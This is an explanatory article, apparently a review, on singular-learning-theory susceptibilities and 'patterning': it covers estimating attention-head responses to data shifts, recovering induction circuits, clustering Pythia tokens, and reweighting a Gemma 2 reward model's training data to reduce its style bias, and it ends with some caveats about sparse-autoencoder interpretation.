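The program estimates the gradient ∇L on a small batch of text, and the noise is a random number with variance ε, drawn for each weight. Without the noise, the weights would stay close to w*. The noise moves them around so that, over many steps, they should visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability. Baker and colleagues did four such runs and kept 200 samples from each.

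### Why no retraining is needed

The observable for an attention head is

φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

with every weight outside the head fixed at its trained value. It measures how much the loss on the Pile rises when only that head's weights move. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, interpret the average of φ over the posterior in terms of slack, meaning how far the head's weights can vary without raising the loss much. A head with a lot of slack has a low average.

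Let ΔL(w) be the loss of weights w on the probe distribution minus their loss on the reference. If the mixture moves a small step h toward the probe distribution, the loss of each setting of the weights changes by hΔL(w). This multiplies the setting's posterior probability by exp(−nβhΔL), or roughly 1 − nβhΔL. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so settings with an above-average ΔL lose probability to those with a below-average ΔL. If the settings that lose probability tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls.

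Covariance measures this tendency of two quantities to rise together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Writing ⟨φ⟩ for the average of φ over the posterior, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance uses only the posterior for the unchanged Pile. Researchers can therefore draw one set of samples for a head, compute the loss of each sample on any number of probe distributions, and estimate the head's response to each distribution without training another model.

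Suppose three samples have φ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and ΔL = 0.30, 0.32 and 0.40. The average of φ is 0.1, the average of ΔL is 0.34, and the average of their product is 0.0373. The covariance is 0.0373 − 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.0033, so χ ≈ −0.0033.

Changing the probabilities directly gives the same answer. With nβ = 30 and h = 0.01, the weights of the three samples change from 1 to 1.012, 1.006 and 0.982. The average of φ falls from 0.1 to 0.099. Dividing this change of −0.001 by nβh = 0.3 gives −0.0033.

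Baker and colleagues compute ΔL for a mixture with 10% probe text, so each of their estimates is a tenth as large as it would be for pure probe text. The scale is arbitrary. A probe distribution that differs greatly from the Pile, such as mathematics problems, can also produce larger values simply because it is a bigger change. Comparing different heads on the same probe distribution is therefore safer than comparing the size of one head's response to different ones.

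Their actual estimate differs slightly from an ordinary covariance because it combines two sets of samples. Only the head's weights vary in the samples used for φ and for the product, but all the model's weights vary in the samples used for the average of ΔL. In the three-sample example, if the second set had an average ΔL of 0.38 instead of 0.34, the estimate would change sign, to +0.0007.

### From domains to single tokens

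A domain such as GitHub contains many patterns, so a response to the whole domain gives little idea of which text the head is responding to. Baker and colleagues therefore also calculate a susceptibility for each token y in its context x. They replace the probe distribution with that single prediction:

χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token. The susceptibility for a domain is the average of these values over the domain's text. As a check, Baker and colleagues compared the averages with susceptibilities that they had estimated directly with 10% probe text. The averages should be ten times as large, and the fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

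A probe distribution identical to the Pile has a susceptibility of zero because the differences between ℓ_xy and L cancel when averaged over the Pile. Individual tokens can still have large values. For one head, the positive values on Pile-CC text added up to about 128,000 and the negative values to about −130,000. The domain's overall susceptibility was −0.0013, compared with 0.016 for GitHub code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the response to Pile-CC is small because Pile-CC makes up so much of the Pile. A domain with a susceptibility near zero may still contain many patterns the head responds to.

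Baker and colleagues appear to have used a Pile subset selected by importance resampling, judging by the subset's name and the paper they cite for it. This method favours text similar to a chosen target, so the subset's domain shares may differ from the Pile's. Any difference would affect which probe distributions give values near zero.

Before analysing the values for single tokens, Baker and colleagues standardise them: for each head, they subtract the mean over all tokens and divide by the standard deviation. They interpret the signs as follows:

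- A negative value means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable. The head seems to help predict the token, which they call expression.
- A positive value means that changes that raise the overall loss tend to make this token more probable. The head seems to work against the token, which they call suppression.

A positive value is weaker evidence of suppression than a negative value is of expression. Suppose the covariance between φ and the loss on a token is 0.02 on average. A token with a covariance of 0.05 gets a value of −0.03 before scaling, which counts as expression. A token whose loss doesn't change when the head's weights change has a covariance of 0, so it gets +0.02 and looks suppressed, although the head has no effect on it. Unless the covariance itself is negative, a positive value shows only that the token depends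 on the head less than the average token does.

Other measures of what a head does give little support for these labels. Baker and colleagues measured how much the loss on each token changed when they switched a head off, and found almost no correlation between that change and susceptibility. They also found no simple relation between susceptibility and a head's direct effect on the scores of output tokens. Susceptibilities may capture something these methods miss, but then these methods can't confirm the interpretation.

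The values depend on how a token is used, so a preference for certain tokens regardless of context can't explain them. For one head, the token "to" in arXiv papers had positive values in ordinary sentences and negative values as part of a LaTeX command for an arrow. For another, the slash in Hacker News discussions had positive values in web addresses and negative values in "either/or" phrases.

### Finding the induction circuit

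Baker and colleagues tested the method on a model whose parts researchers already understood fairly well. It has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no feed-forward components. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) had already identified the heads in its induction circuit, which work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text has already included "Harry Potter", for example, the circuit makes "Potter" more probable after the next "Harry".

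They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, mostly individual domains of the Pile, and computed a susceptibility for every token and head, which gave each token eight values per layer. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The table shows the share of the variance that each of the first three components explains.

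| Component | First layer | Second layer | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word beginnings and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings against repeated sequences |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets, less clearly |

The first component is nearly the same for every head, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Baker and colleagues think it reflects the model's ability to split text into words.

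Part of the similarity between heads could be an artifact of how Baker and colleagues estimate susceptibilities. The estimates for all the heads share a set of samples in which all the weights vary. For any given token, these samples add the same quantity to each head's estimate, multiplied by that head's average φ. This would make the heads look more alike than they are. Baker and colleagues don't separate this contribution from the rest.

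The second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. In the first layer, the circuit's three heads have positive weights and the other five have negative weights. In the second layer, the two induction heads have positive weights and the other six have negative weights. The heads in the circuit tend to express repeated sequences, while the others tend to suppress them.

The second component is probably not noise, even though it explains only 0.39% of the variance in the second layer. That is almost half of the 0.86% left after the first component. Its signs also match the known circuit exactly. Random signs would divide eight heads this way about once in 128 tries, and the match occurs in both layers. The same division appeared in three more models that differed only in their random seed, although different heads formed the circuit in each.

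Baker and colleagues also analysed the susceptibilities for whole domains at 29 checkpoints, instead of the values for single tokens at the end of training. The second component, which now explained 10.8% of the variance, again separated the induction heads from most of the other heads in the second layer. This makes it much less likely that the result depends on the choice of tokens. The evidence for the third component is weaker, because it gave positive weights to three heads that help match brackets but also to two others.

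The researchers already knew the circuit, so the experiment shows that susceptibilities can recover a known circuit but leaves open whether someone could have discovered it from susceptibilities alone. A component has no label, so a researcher still has to look at the heads and tokens and decide what they have in common.

### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M without choosing the patterns beforehand. They sampled 60,000 tokens with their contexts from each of 13 Pile domains. For each of these 780,000 tokens, they computed a vector of susceptibilities, one for each of 32 model components, most of them attention heads. They then looked for groups of tokens with similar vectors.

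They expected such groups because of an argument about why a token follows its context. The conditional probabilities of all tokens in all contexts form a matrix, which a standard decomposition splits into patterns called modes. In their simplest example, one context that ends in a full stop is always followed by a capitalised word, a second is always followed by a new line, and a third can be followed by either. The decomposition gives one mode for what the two continuations have in common and another for the contrast between them. The third context does not contribute to the contrast mode.

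A token's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, where each weight reflects how much that mode explains the token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar vectors. Nobody can compute the modes of the real Pile, so the match between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

To find the clusters, Gordon and colleagues first subtracted the response common to all 32 components, which would otherwise have dominated the distances between vectors. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, which is the total strength of the links leaving a group divided by the total strength of all its members' links. If the members' links total 1,000 in strength and those leaving the group total 200, the conductance is 0.2. They started the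 search from random tokens and excluded the large, dense mass in the middle of the data, which left 510 clusters.

Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk for multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket after a function name is separate from one before a multiple-choice option. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Several clusters correspond to successive parts of a web page's code, from the opening bracket of a tag to its name, attributes and closing tag.

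Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labeled the clusters, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters more closely. In most of these, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

The clusters partly reflect how the researchers sampled the text. They weighted all 13 domains equally, so DeepMind's mathematics problems made up 7.7% of the sample's tokens, more than twice their share of the Pile's. This probably helps explain why so many clusters concern algebra exercises. One cluster consists of the commas in Enron's lists of email addresses. The number of clusters on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model is devoted to it.

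The paper also appeared a month before EleutherAI corrected its Pythia-14M page, so Gordon and colleagues may have studied the model trained on the deduplicated Pile. The broad patterns would probably hold for either model.

### Checks on the clusters

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's activations using only a few active features at a time. The available autoencoders were for Pythia-70M, so the comparison changed both the model and the method. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens in at least 80% of the contexts they examined. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%).

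Some matches could arise by chance, because each of the three layers has 32,768 features. But most of the matching features were unusually active on fewer than 5% of the tokens from other clusters, so they were fairly specific. The meaning of a match is less clear, because a group made by collecting every "will" in the Pile might also match a feature. Comparing the clusters with such groups would show how much the susceptibilities add.

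The researchers repeated the analysis on five larger Pythia models. The table shows the number of clusters in each, with two of the sampler settings.

| Model | Components | nβ | Steps between samples | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 3 | 55 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 3 | 120 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | 3 | 200 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 3 | 140 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 10 | 160 | 241 |
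| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 10 | 160 | 249 |

Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the fall in the number of clusters probably reflects a problem with the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that a model's response to many patterns at once may blur the groups.

A more direct comparison used the groups from Pythia-14M but calculated their conductance with susceptibilities from the larger models. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens, so tokens grouped together in the smallest model stay fairly close together in the others. Random groups are easy to beat, though, because many clusters consist of a single repeated token. All the models also learned from nearly the same text. The result is good evidence that the models respond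 to some of the same patterns, but not that they process them in the same way.

### How much depends on the sampler

Baker and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the quality of its samples. Successive samples resemble one another, so 200 of them contain less information than 200 independent ones. Researchers also don't yet understand well how the settings affect the estimates.

The most basic concern is that the samples may not depend on the loss. If the pull toward w* and the random noise dominated, the susceptibilities would describe random disturbance of the weights rather than the posterior. Gordon and colleagues tested this by setting nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling formula and leaves only the pull and the noise.

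The new susceptibilities had a low to moderate correlation with the originals. The 32 components responded more alike, with the first principal component explaining 87% of the variance instead of 71%. The number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and the method no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The loss therefore contributes something that random noise doesn't. But noise alone produced more than half as many clusters, so finding clusters is weak evidence that the sampler is exploring the posterior correctly.

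The settings also determine which details of the loss count. In Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a formula for a simple bowl-shaped loss makes this clear. There, nβ times the average of φ is a sum over directions in which the weights can move. A direction in which the loss has curvature μ contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

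With γ = 300 and μ = 10, a direction contributes 0.25 when nβ is 30, as in Baker and colleagues' analysis, but only 0.045 when nβ is 3, as in the analysis of Pythia-14M. The same direction therefore contributes more than five times as much in the first analysis. nβ also changes from 3 to 10 between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which makes it harder to attribute differences between those models to their size.

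Ji and colleagues also found a serious problem with sampling in Pythia-1B. With the usual pull toward w*, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the researchers made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, it overwhelmed the loss, and the samples reflected only the pull and the noise. They were studying the local learning coefficient (nβ times the average of φ) rather than susceptibilities, but both depend on the same kind of samples. The finding therefore casts doubt on susceptibilities for the largest Pythia models in the table. It has less bearing on the 3-million-parameter model, where the results agree with a circuit identified by other means.

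Close to the trained weights, much of what the sampler measures is curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Ji and colleagues measured curvature another way for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward components of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, using a task in which the model has to close brackets in the right order. They compared changes in each component's total curvature with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on that component.

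The two tended to change together between adjacent checkpoints, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. This supports the idea that the shape of the loss reflects what a component does. However, most of the relationship was a trend shared across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence of which component performs the task. A useful next step would be to calculate how much of each susceptibility estimate can be explained by curvature alone.

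The method is expensive even though it avoids retraining, because each component needs its own samples and the cost grows with the number of heads. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to analyse the 384 heads of Pythia-410M at one checkpoint, and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. They estimate that analysing a model at checkpoints throughout training usually costs about as much as training it. The method has an advantage over retraining when a researcher wants to test many shifts in the data, because each additional probe distribution only requires computing more losses on the same samples.

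### From the posterior to a retrained model

A susceptibility predicts how the posterior would shift, but developers train models with gradient descent. Wang and Murfet, who use susceptibilities to choose training data, acknowledge that the correspondence between posterior shifts and the effects of gradient descent is a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. The local posterior also covers only weights near the trained model's, so samples from it could miss changes that would have begun early in training, such as a head developing an entirely different function because the data contained more code.

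Retraining can test the predictions. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, ran this test on a task that didn't involve language. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied cells always ran from bottom to top. A number h between 0.35 and 0.6 controlled how densely the cells were filled. They varied h instead of mixing in a probe distribution, and used the model's loss as the observable.

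Hitchcock and colleagues measured the susceptibility for critical cells, which must be occupied for the path to reach the top. It was larger when the grids were sparser, which they took to mean that sparse grids would make it easier for a model to learn to build a connected path. They then retrained the model and found that it learned to produce connected paths faster on mixtures weighted toward sparse grids and more slowly on mixtures weighted toward dense ones.

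The method therefore predicted the direction of a real training effect, though only for a small model and artificial data with one adjustable property, density. Shifting the Pile toward GitHub changes vocabulary, formatting and subject matter together, and the density result doesn't show that susceptibilities can predict the effects of such a mixed change or their size.

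## Choosing data to change a model's internal structure

A susceptibility predicts how part of a model would respond to a small change in the training text. Wang and Murfet reverse this calculation in a method they call patterning. They start with a desired response, such as a stronger induction circuit, and calculate which change in the data should produce it. Algorithms such as DoReMi also choose data, but to lower the loss rather than to change particular structures in the model.

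Training new models on the chosen data also tests a prediction made from the reference distribution, as retraining did in the experiment with grids.

### Working backwards from a response

Let dh be a list of small changes in the data, one for each kind of text, and let dμ be the resulting changes in the averages of the observables. Leaving out constant factors,

dμ = χ dh

where χ is a matrix of susceptibilities with a row for each observable and a column for each kind of text. The reverse calculation is

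dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of χ. Many different changes in the data may produce the same response, and the pseudoinverse picks the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose there are two attention heads and two kinds of text, with these susceptibilities:

| | More code | More legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Head B | 0.9 | 1.1 |

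To raise both observables by 1, a researcher would add half a unit of each kind of text, since 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. To raise A by 1 and lower B by 1, the researcher would add five units of code and remove five of legal text, which for head A gives 5 × 1.1 − 5 × 0.9 = 1. The second target takes ten times as much change because the heads respond almost alike, so removing legal text cancels most of the effect of adding code.

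A singular value decomposition finds these pairings of a data change with a response and gives each pairing a strength, called its singular value. In the example, the strength is 2 for moving both heads together and 0.2 for moving them apart. The pseudoinverse divides by the strength, so weakly coupled responses require large data changes. Such changes may be far too large for a first-order estimate to hold, or may be impossible, since a corpus can't contain a negative amount of legal text. Small errors in the susceptibilities also matter more. If the true values were 1.05 and 0.95 instead of 1.1 and 0.9, the same five-unit changes would move the heads apart by half as much as intended.

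Some targets cannot be reached. If all four entries were 1, the heads would always move by the same amount. If the target were to raise A by 1 and leave B alone, the pseudoinverse would give a data change that raises both by 0.5, the nearest possible response. If the target were to move them in opposite directions by equal amounts, it would give no change to the data.

### Speeding up or blocking the induction circuit

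Wang and Murfet first tried this on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter architecture in which Baker and colleagues had recovered the induction circuit, again using a subset of the Pile. The second principal component of the susceptibilities links that circuit to repeated sequences in the text. A target along this component is easy to solve for with the pseudoinverse, because the solution just gives the matching tokens more or less weight.

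They computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads on every token in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text, then scored each token on the second component. Tokens in repeated sequences had strongly negative scores. When they trained new models, they multiplied the loss on tokens scoring below −2 by a weight a, left tokens scoring above 0 at a weight of 1, and used intermediate weights for scores between −2 and 0. With a = 0, a model is not trained to predict the most strongly repeated tokens but still uses them as context for later ones.

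They trained four models with different seeds at each of a = 0, 1, 2 and 4, with a = 1 as the control. Training lasted about 20,000 steps, or about five passes over the scored text. To see whether the circuit had formed, they measured how much each head attended to the previous token and to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Neither measure uses susceptibilities, so the check was independent of the method.

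With a = 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a = 2 or 4, they formed earlier than in the control models and ended up stronger. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a = 4 often had three. In the one model of each kind that Wang and Murfet analysed, the second component explained 0.98% of the variance with a = 0 and 2.96% in the control.

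In the models Wang and Murfet compared, every altered weighting also gave a higher loss on the original text than the control, and a = 0 gave the highest. Blocking the circuit changed the heads' susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets as well.

The results are strong evidence that training a model to predict these tokens drives the formation of the circuit, but weaker evidence that researchers need susceptibilities to find the tokens. Anyone who knows what an induction head does might think of reweighting repeated sequences, and a simple search could find them. The experiment did not compare its results with those from tokens chosen that way. Wang and Murfet also simplified the formula by changing only the weight of repeated sequences. The second component contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, so a full solution would lower the weight of one while raising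 the other.

In two further checks, Wang and Murfet edited the text by hand, without calculating the edits from susceptibilities, and looked at a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. On the original map, long runs of spaces form a fin-shaped group. When they shortened every run to a single space and retrained the model, the fin broke up. When they instead turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50 brackets, a new fin appeared for brackets. The checks show that changing the text can both remove and create structure that susceptibilities detect.

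### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The next experiment is a harder test because the right data aren't obvious beforehand. A small transformer classifies sequences of up to 40 round brackets by whether they are correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data leave out every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by comparing the two counts (the Equal-Count rule). The omitted sequences show which rule a model learned, because only the Equal-Count rule accepts them.

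When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near that solution. For n training examples,

log(probability of Nested / probability of Equal-Count) ≈ (λ_Equal − λ_Nested) log n

A susceptibility is a kind of rate of change of this coefficient, as Baker and colleagues point out. Wang and Murfet could therefore look for training examples that would raise the coefficient of one solution more than the other's. They computed susceptibilities for 1,024 examples and compared the three existing models that were closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of example stood out:

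- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". They should raise the coefficient of Nested.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more of one bracket than of the other and spend much of their length with more brackets closed than opened, as in "))((((". They should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject almost-nested and almost-equal sequences, so adding these sequences gives no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the incorrect sequences in the 200,000-example training set with about 18,300 almost-nested sequences, each included twice. In another version, they used about 19,000 almost-equal sequences, each included four times. They then trained 100 models on the original dataset and 100 on each modified version, using ten seeds and ten data orders.

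| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost-nested sequences | 0.004 |
| With almost-equal sequences | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means the model learned Nested, and an accuracy near 0 means it learned Equal-Count. All 100 models trained with the almost-nested sequences learned Equal-Count. The almost-equal sequences moved the average accuracy toward Nested, but by less. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to rarity, because about 0.5% of randomly generated sequences are almost nested and 3.7% are almost equal, so adding almost-nested sequences changes the data more. The two edits pushed the models in opposite directions, so general disruption from replacing examples can't explain both results.

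The coefficients followed the prediction in only one case. Adding almost-nested sequences raised the coefficient for models that used Nested and hardly changed it for the others, as intended. Almost-equal sequences were supposed to raise the coefficient for models that used Equal-Count, but it fell for all the models measured, and fell most for those that used Nested. Nested still gained an advantage, so the retrained models shifted the right way, but for a reason Wang and Murfet's calculation hadn't predicted. The retrained models alone would not have shown that the prediction had failed.

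### Correcting a bias in a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the method to a much larger model in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Reward models often learn to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses, partly because the response marked as better is often the longer one.

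The reference distribution was 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset, and the model was Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues measured the model's bias toward elaborate style with RM-Bench, which pairs good and bad responses written in plain or elaborate styles. The better response is more elaborate in Easy pairs and less elaborate in Hard pairs, while the styles match in Normal pairs. A model trained on the original data chose the better response in 87.6% of Easy pairs but only 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

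The observables were the losses on these three groups. Wang and colleagues asked for a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on Normal and Hard pairs, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They gave training pair j the weight

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ†dμ)_j

where α = 250 sets the strength of the change. The weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. For the 5.3% of pairs with a negative weight, they swapped the labels, so that the model learned to prefer the response originally marked as worse. The intervention therefore changed some of the training labels as well as the proportions.

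The table gives the percentage of correct choices after retraining, averaged over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models. The last row comes from a finer target that used 15 losses, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
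| Reweighted, three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

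Accuracy fell by 44 points on one group of Easy pairs, in which a harmless question sounds dangerous and the better response is a full answer rather than a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. To test this explanation, which until then rested on a correlation, they reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained. The fall shrank to 13 points, and the gain on Hard pairs remained.

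### Comparison with simpler methods

The closest alternative, SteerRM, suppresses activations related to formatting while a reward model runs and requires no retraining. Its largest reported gains on Hard pairs are 10.3 points in its main form and 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench examples to choose the activations. Patterning with three losses gained 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The figures come from different reward models, so they don't establish which method is better. Patterning requires far more computation. Calculating the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

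Wang and colleagues also tested whether they could get the same result by giving less weight to pairs in which the better response was longer. In a single run, this raised accuracy on Hard pairs to 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. This intervention was much stronger than patterning, though. By their formula, its weights ran from about −1.5 to 3.4, while most of patterning's were between 0.4 and 1.5. They acknowledge that they didn't tune the strength, and a gentler version might have done as well as patterning.

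With no new susceptibilities computed, the same weights also raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1, which is from a different family, gained only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Developers might therefore compute weights on a small model and reuse them on a larger one from the same family.

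The test scores are probably somewhat inflated, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main measure of success, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the target and its strength. They also measured accuracy, not changes inside the model. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that susceptibilities with losses as observables are a form of influence function, while those with observables tied to model components relate the components to patterns in the data. The reward-model experiment is therefore evidence that the method can change behaviour, and the evidence about internal structure comes mainly from the two small-model experiments.

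### The posterior and gradient descent

Patterning relies on the hypothesis that gradient descent finds solutions with high posterior probability. As evidence, Wang and Murfet cite *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), who repeatedly trained standard networks until they made no errors on the training data. They compared how often training arrived at each function with that function's posterior probability. The two correlated strongly, and the same small set of functions dominated both, though there were smaller differences.

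This supports the assumption only indirectly. A language model never predicts ordinary text without error. Also, the study's posterior covered every solution that fitted the data, whereas susceptibilities use a local posterior around a single trained model.

The bracket experiment provides more direct evidence about the assumption. In both altered datasets, the rule whose coefficient fell relative to the other's became more common after training, as the posterior would predict. The proportions fit the posterior less well. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 between the coefficients would give posterior odds of about 450 to 1, so unless the coefficients are almost equal, training should nearly always produce the same rule. Yet training on the original data produced both. The posterior may be better at predicting which rule a change in the data will make more common than how many models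 will change.

### How far a first-order estimate reaches

The formula describes a small change to the data, but all three experiments made much larger ones, such as removing a token's loss entirely or swapping a pair's labels. Wang and Murfet suggest that the size of the changes may be why the coefficients moved unexpectedly when they added almost-equal sequences.

To first order, the losses in the reward-model experiment should change by αβ times the target, where β is 300 divided by the number of training pairs, or about 0.004. With α = 250, αβ is about 1, so the loss on Hard pairs should fall by about 2. A model that guesses has a loss of only 0.69, and no loss can fall below zero, so the predicted size can hardly be right. Accuracy on Normal pairs also fell slightly, although the target was a lower loss there. Wang and colleagues conclude that the theory gives a direction for the change,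 and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

Inverting the matrix adds another source of error. Wang and colleagues note Elliott and Murfet's warning that the pseudoinverse of an estimated matrix can be a poor estimate of the true pseudoinverse, even when the matrix itself is estimated well. Ridge regularisation, a standard correction, limits the influence of weakly coupled directions, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it would change their results.

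Researchers could stay closer to the range where the formula holds by changing the data in small steps and recomputing the susceptibilities after each one. Hitchcock and colleagues have already estimated susceptibilities at data distributions other than the one a model was trained on. Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the data repeatedly during training, but so far they have changed it only at the start. The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. For the 3-million-parameter model, computing susceptibilities for enough tokens to run the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, which would avoid computing one for every token.

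## Reading activations against a sample of the Pile

Researchers can also use a reference distribution as sample text for describing a finished model's activations. The text they choose limits which patterns they can find.

### Top-activating examples

The simplest method is to run the model on a few million tokens, record the value of one neuron (a single number in a layer's activations) at each token, and list the passages where that value is highest. If the top 20 passages all contain legal citations, a researcher might conclude that the neuron detects legal citations.

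Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on legal citations and 6 on recipe quantities. The list of its top-activating examples will contain only citations if the sample has plenty of court opinions, but it will fill with recipe quantities if the sample consists of food blogs, so the same neuron will get a different label.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT, an older Google language model. One neuron seemed to represent different concepts depending on whether the text came from Quora questions, Wikipedia or books. They concluded that such neurons, and combinations of neurons, encode something far more complex than a single concept. They attribute the problem partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the text, since any common corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

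The Pile's variety should help when interpreting neurons from their activations. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for its own results, because the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two Pile domains. But two of 22 domains is a weak requirement, and top examples don't show what a neuron does at moderate activations.

Small samples also miss rare patterns. If a pattern occurs once in ten million tokens on average, a random sample of 4.2 million tokens has about a 66% chance of not containing it.

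### Sparse autoencoders and their training text

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to split a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for an activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, f(x) is how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a constant vector. Most features have zero activation on any one token. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x. People rated the features as much easier to interpret than neurons.

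To find the features, the training program minimises the average over a chosen body of text of

reconstruction error + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The average is where the choice of text matters. A feature that reduces the error by 2 on one token in 100,000 lowers the average by 0.00002. A feature that reduces it by only 0.1, but on one token in 100, lowers the average by 0.001, which is 50 times as much. A dictionary has a limited number of features, so a pattern that is rare in the text may not get one, even if the language model represents it clearly.

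Changing this text is therefore a data intervention, but on the autoencoder rather than the language model. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Pile as the standard dataset for training these autoencoders and uses a copy without the copyrighted domains.

### The settings behind one feature

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary features, lists the settings for each feature. One of its pages covers a feature from the first layer of a Pythia-70M model. The model and the feature's dictionary, which has 32,768 features, were both trained on the deduplicated Pile. The page's examples instead come from a sample of the "uncopyrighted" Pile, with 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens.

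These choices limit what a visitor can learn about a feature. The "uncopyrighted" copy lacks film subtitles and nearly all modern books, so a feature for film dialogue might have no good examples. A feature that responds when a passage repeats something from 500 tokens earlier could never respond that way in a 128-token prompt. The settings also don't specify how the site drew its prompts from the documents. Court opinions would make up about 8% of the prompts if the site drew prompts in proportion to document length, but only about 3% if it drew one from each document.

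GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled this feature "references to empirical evidence or data". According to the page, the feature is active on 0.013% of tokens, which would be about 545 tokens in a sample of this size. But the page reports no known activations, so visitors have no passages to check the label against.

### Dictionaries from the Pile and from chat text

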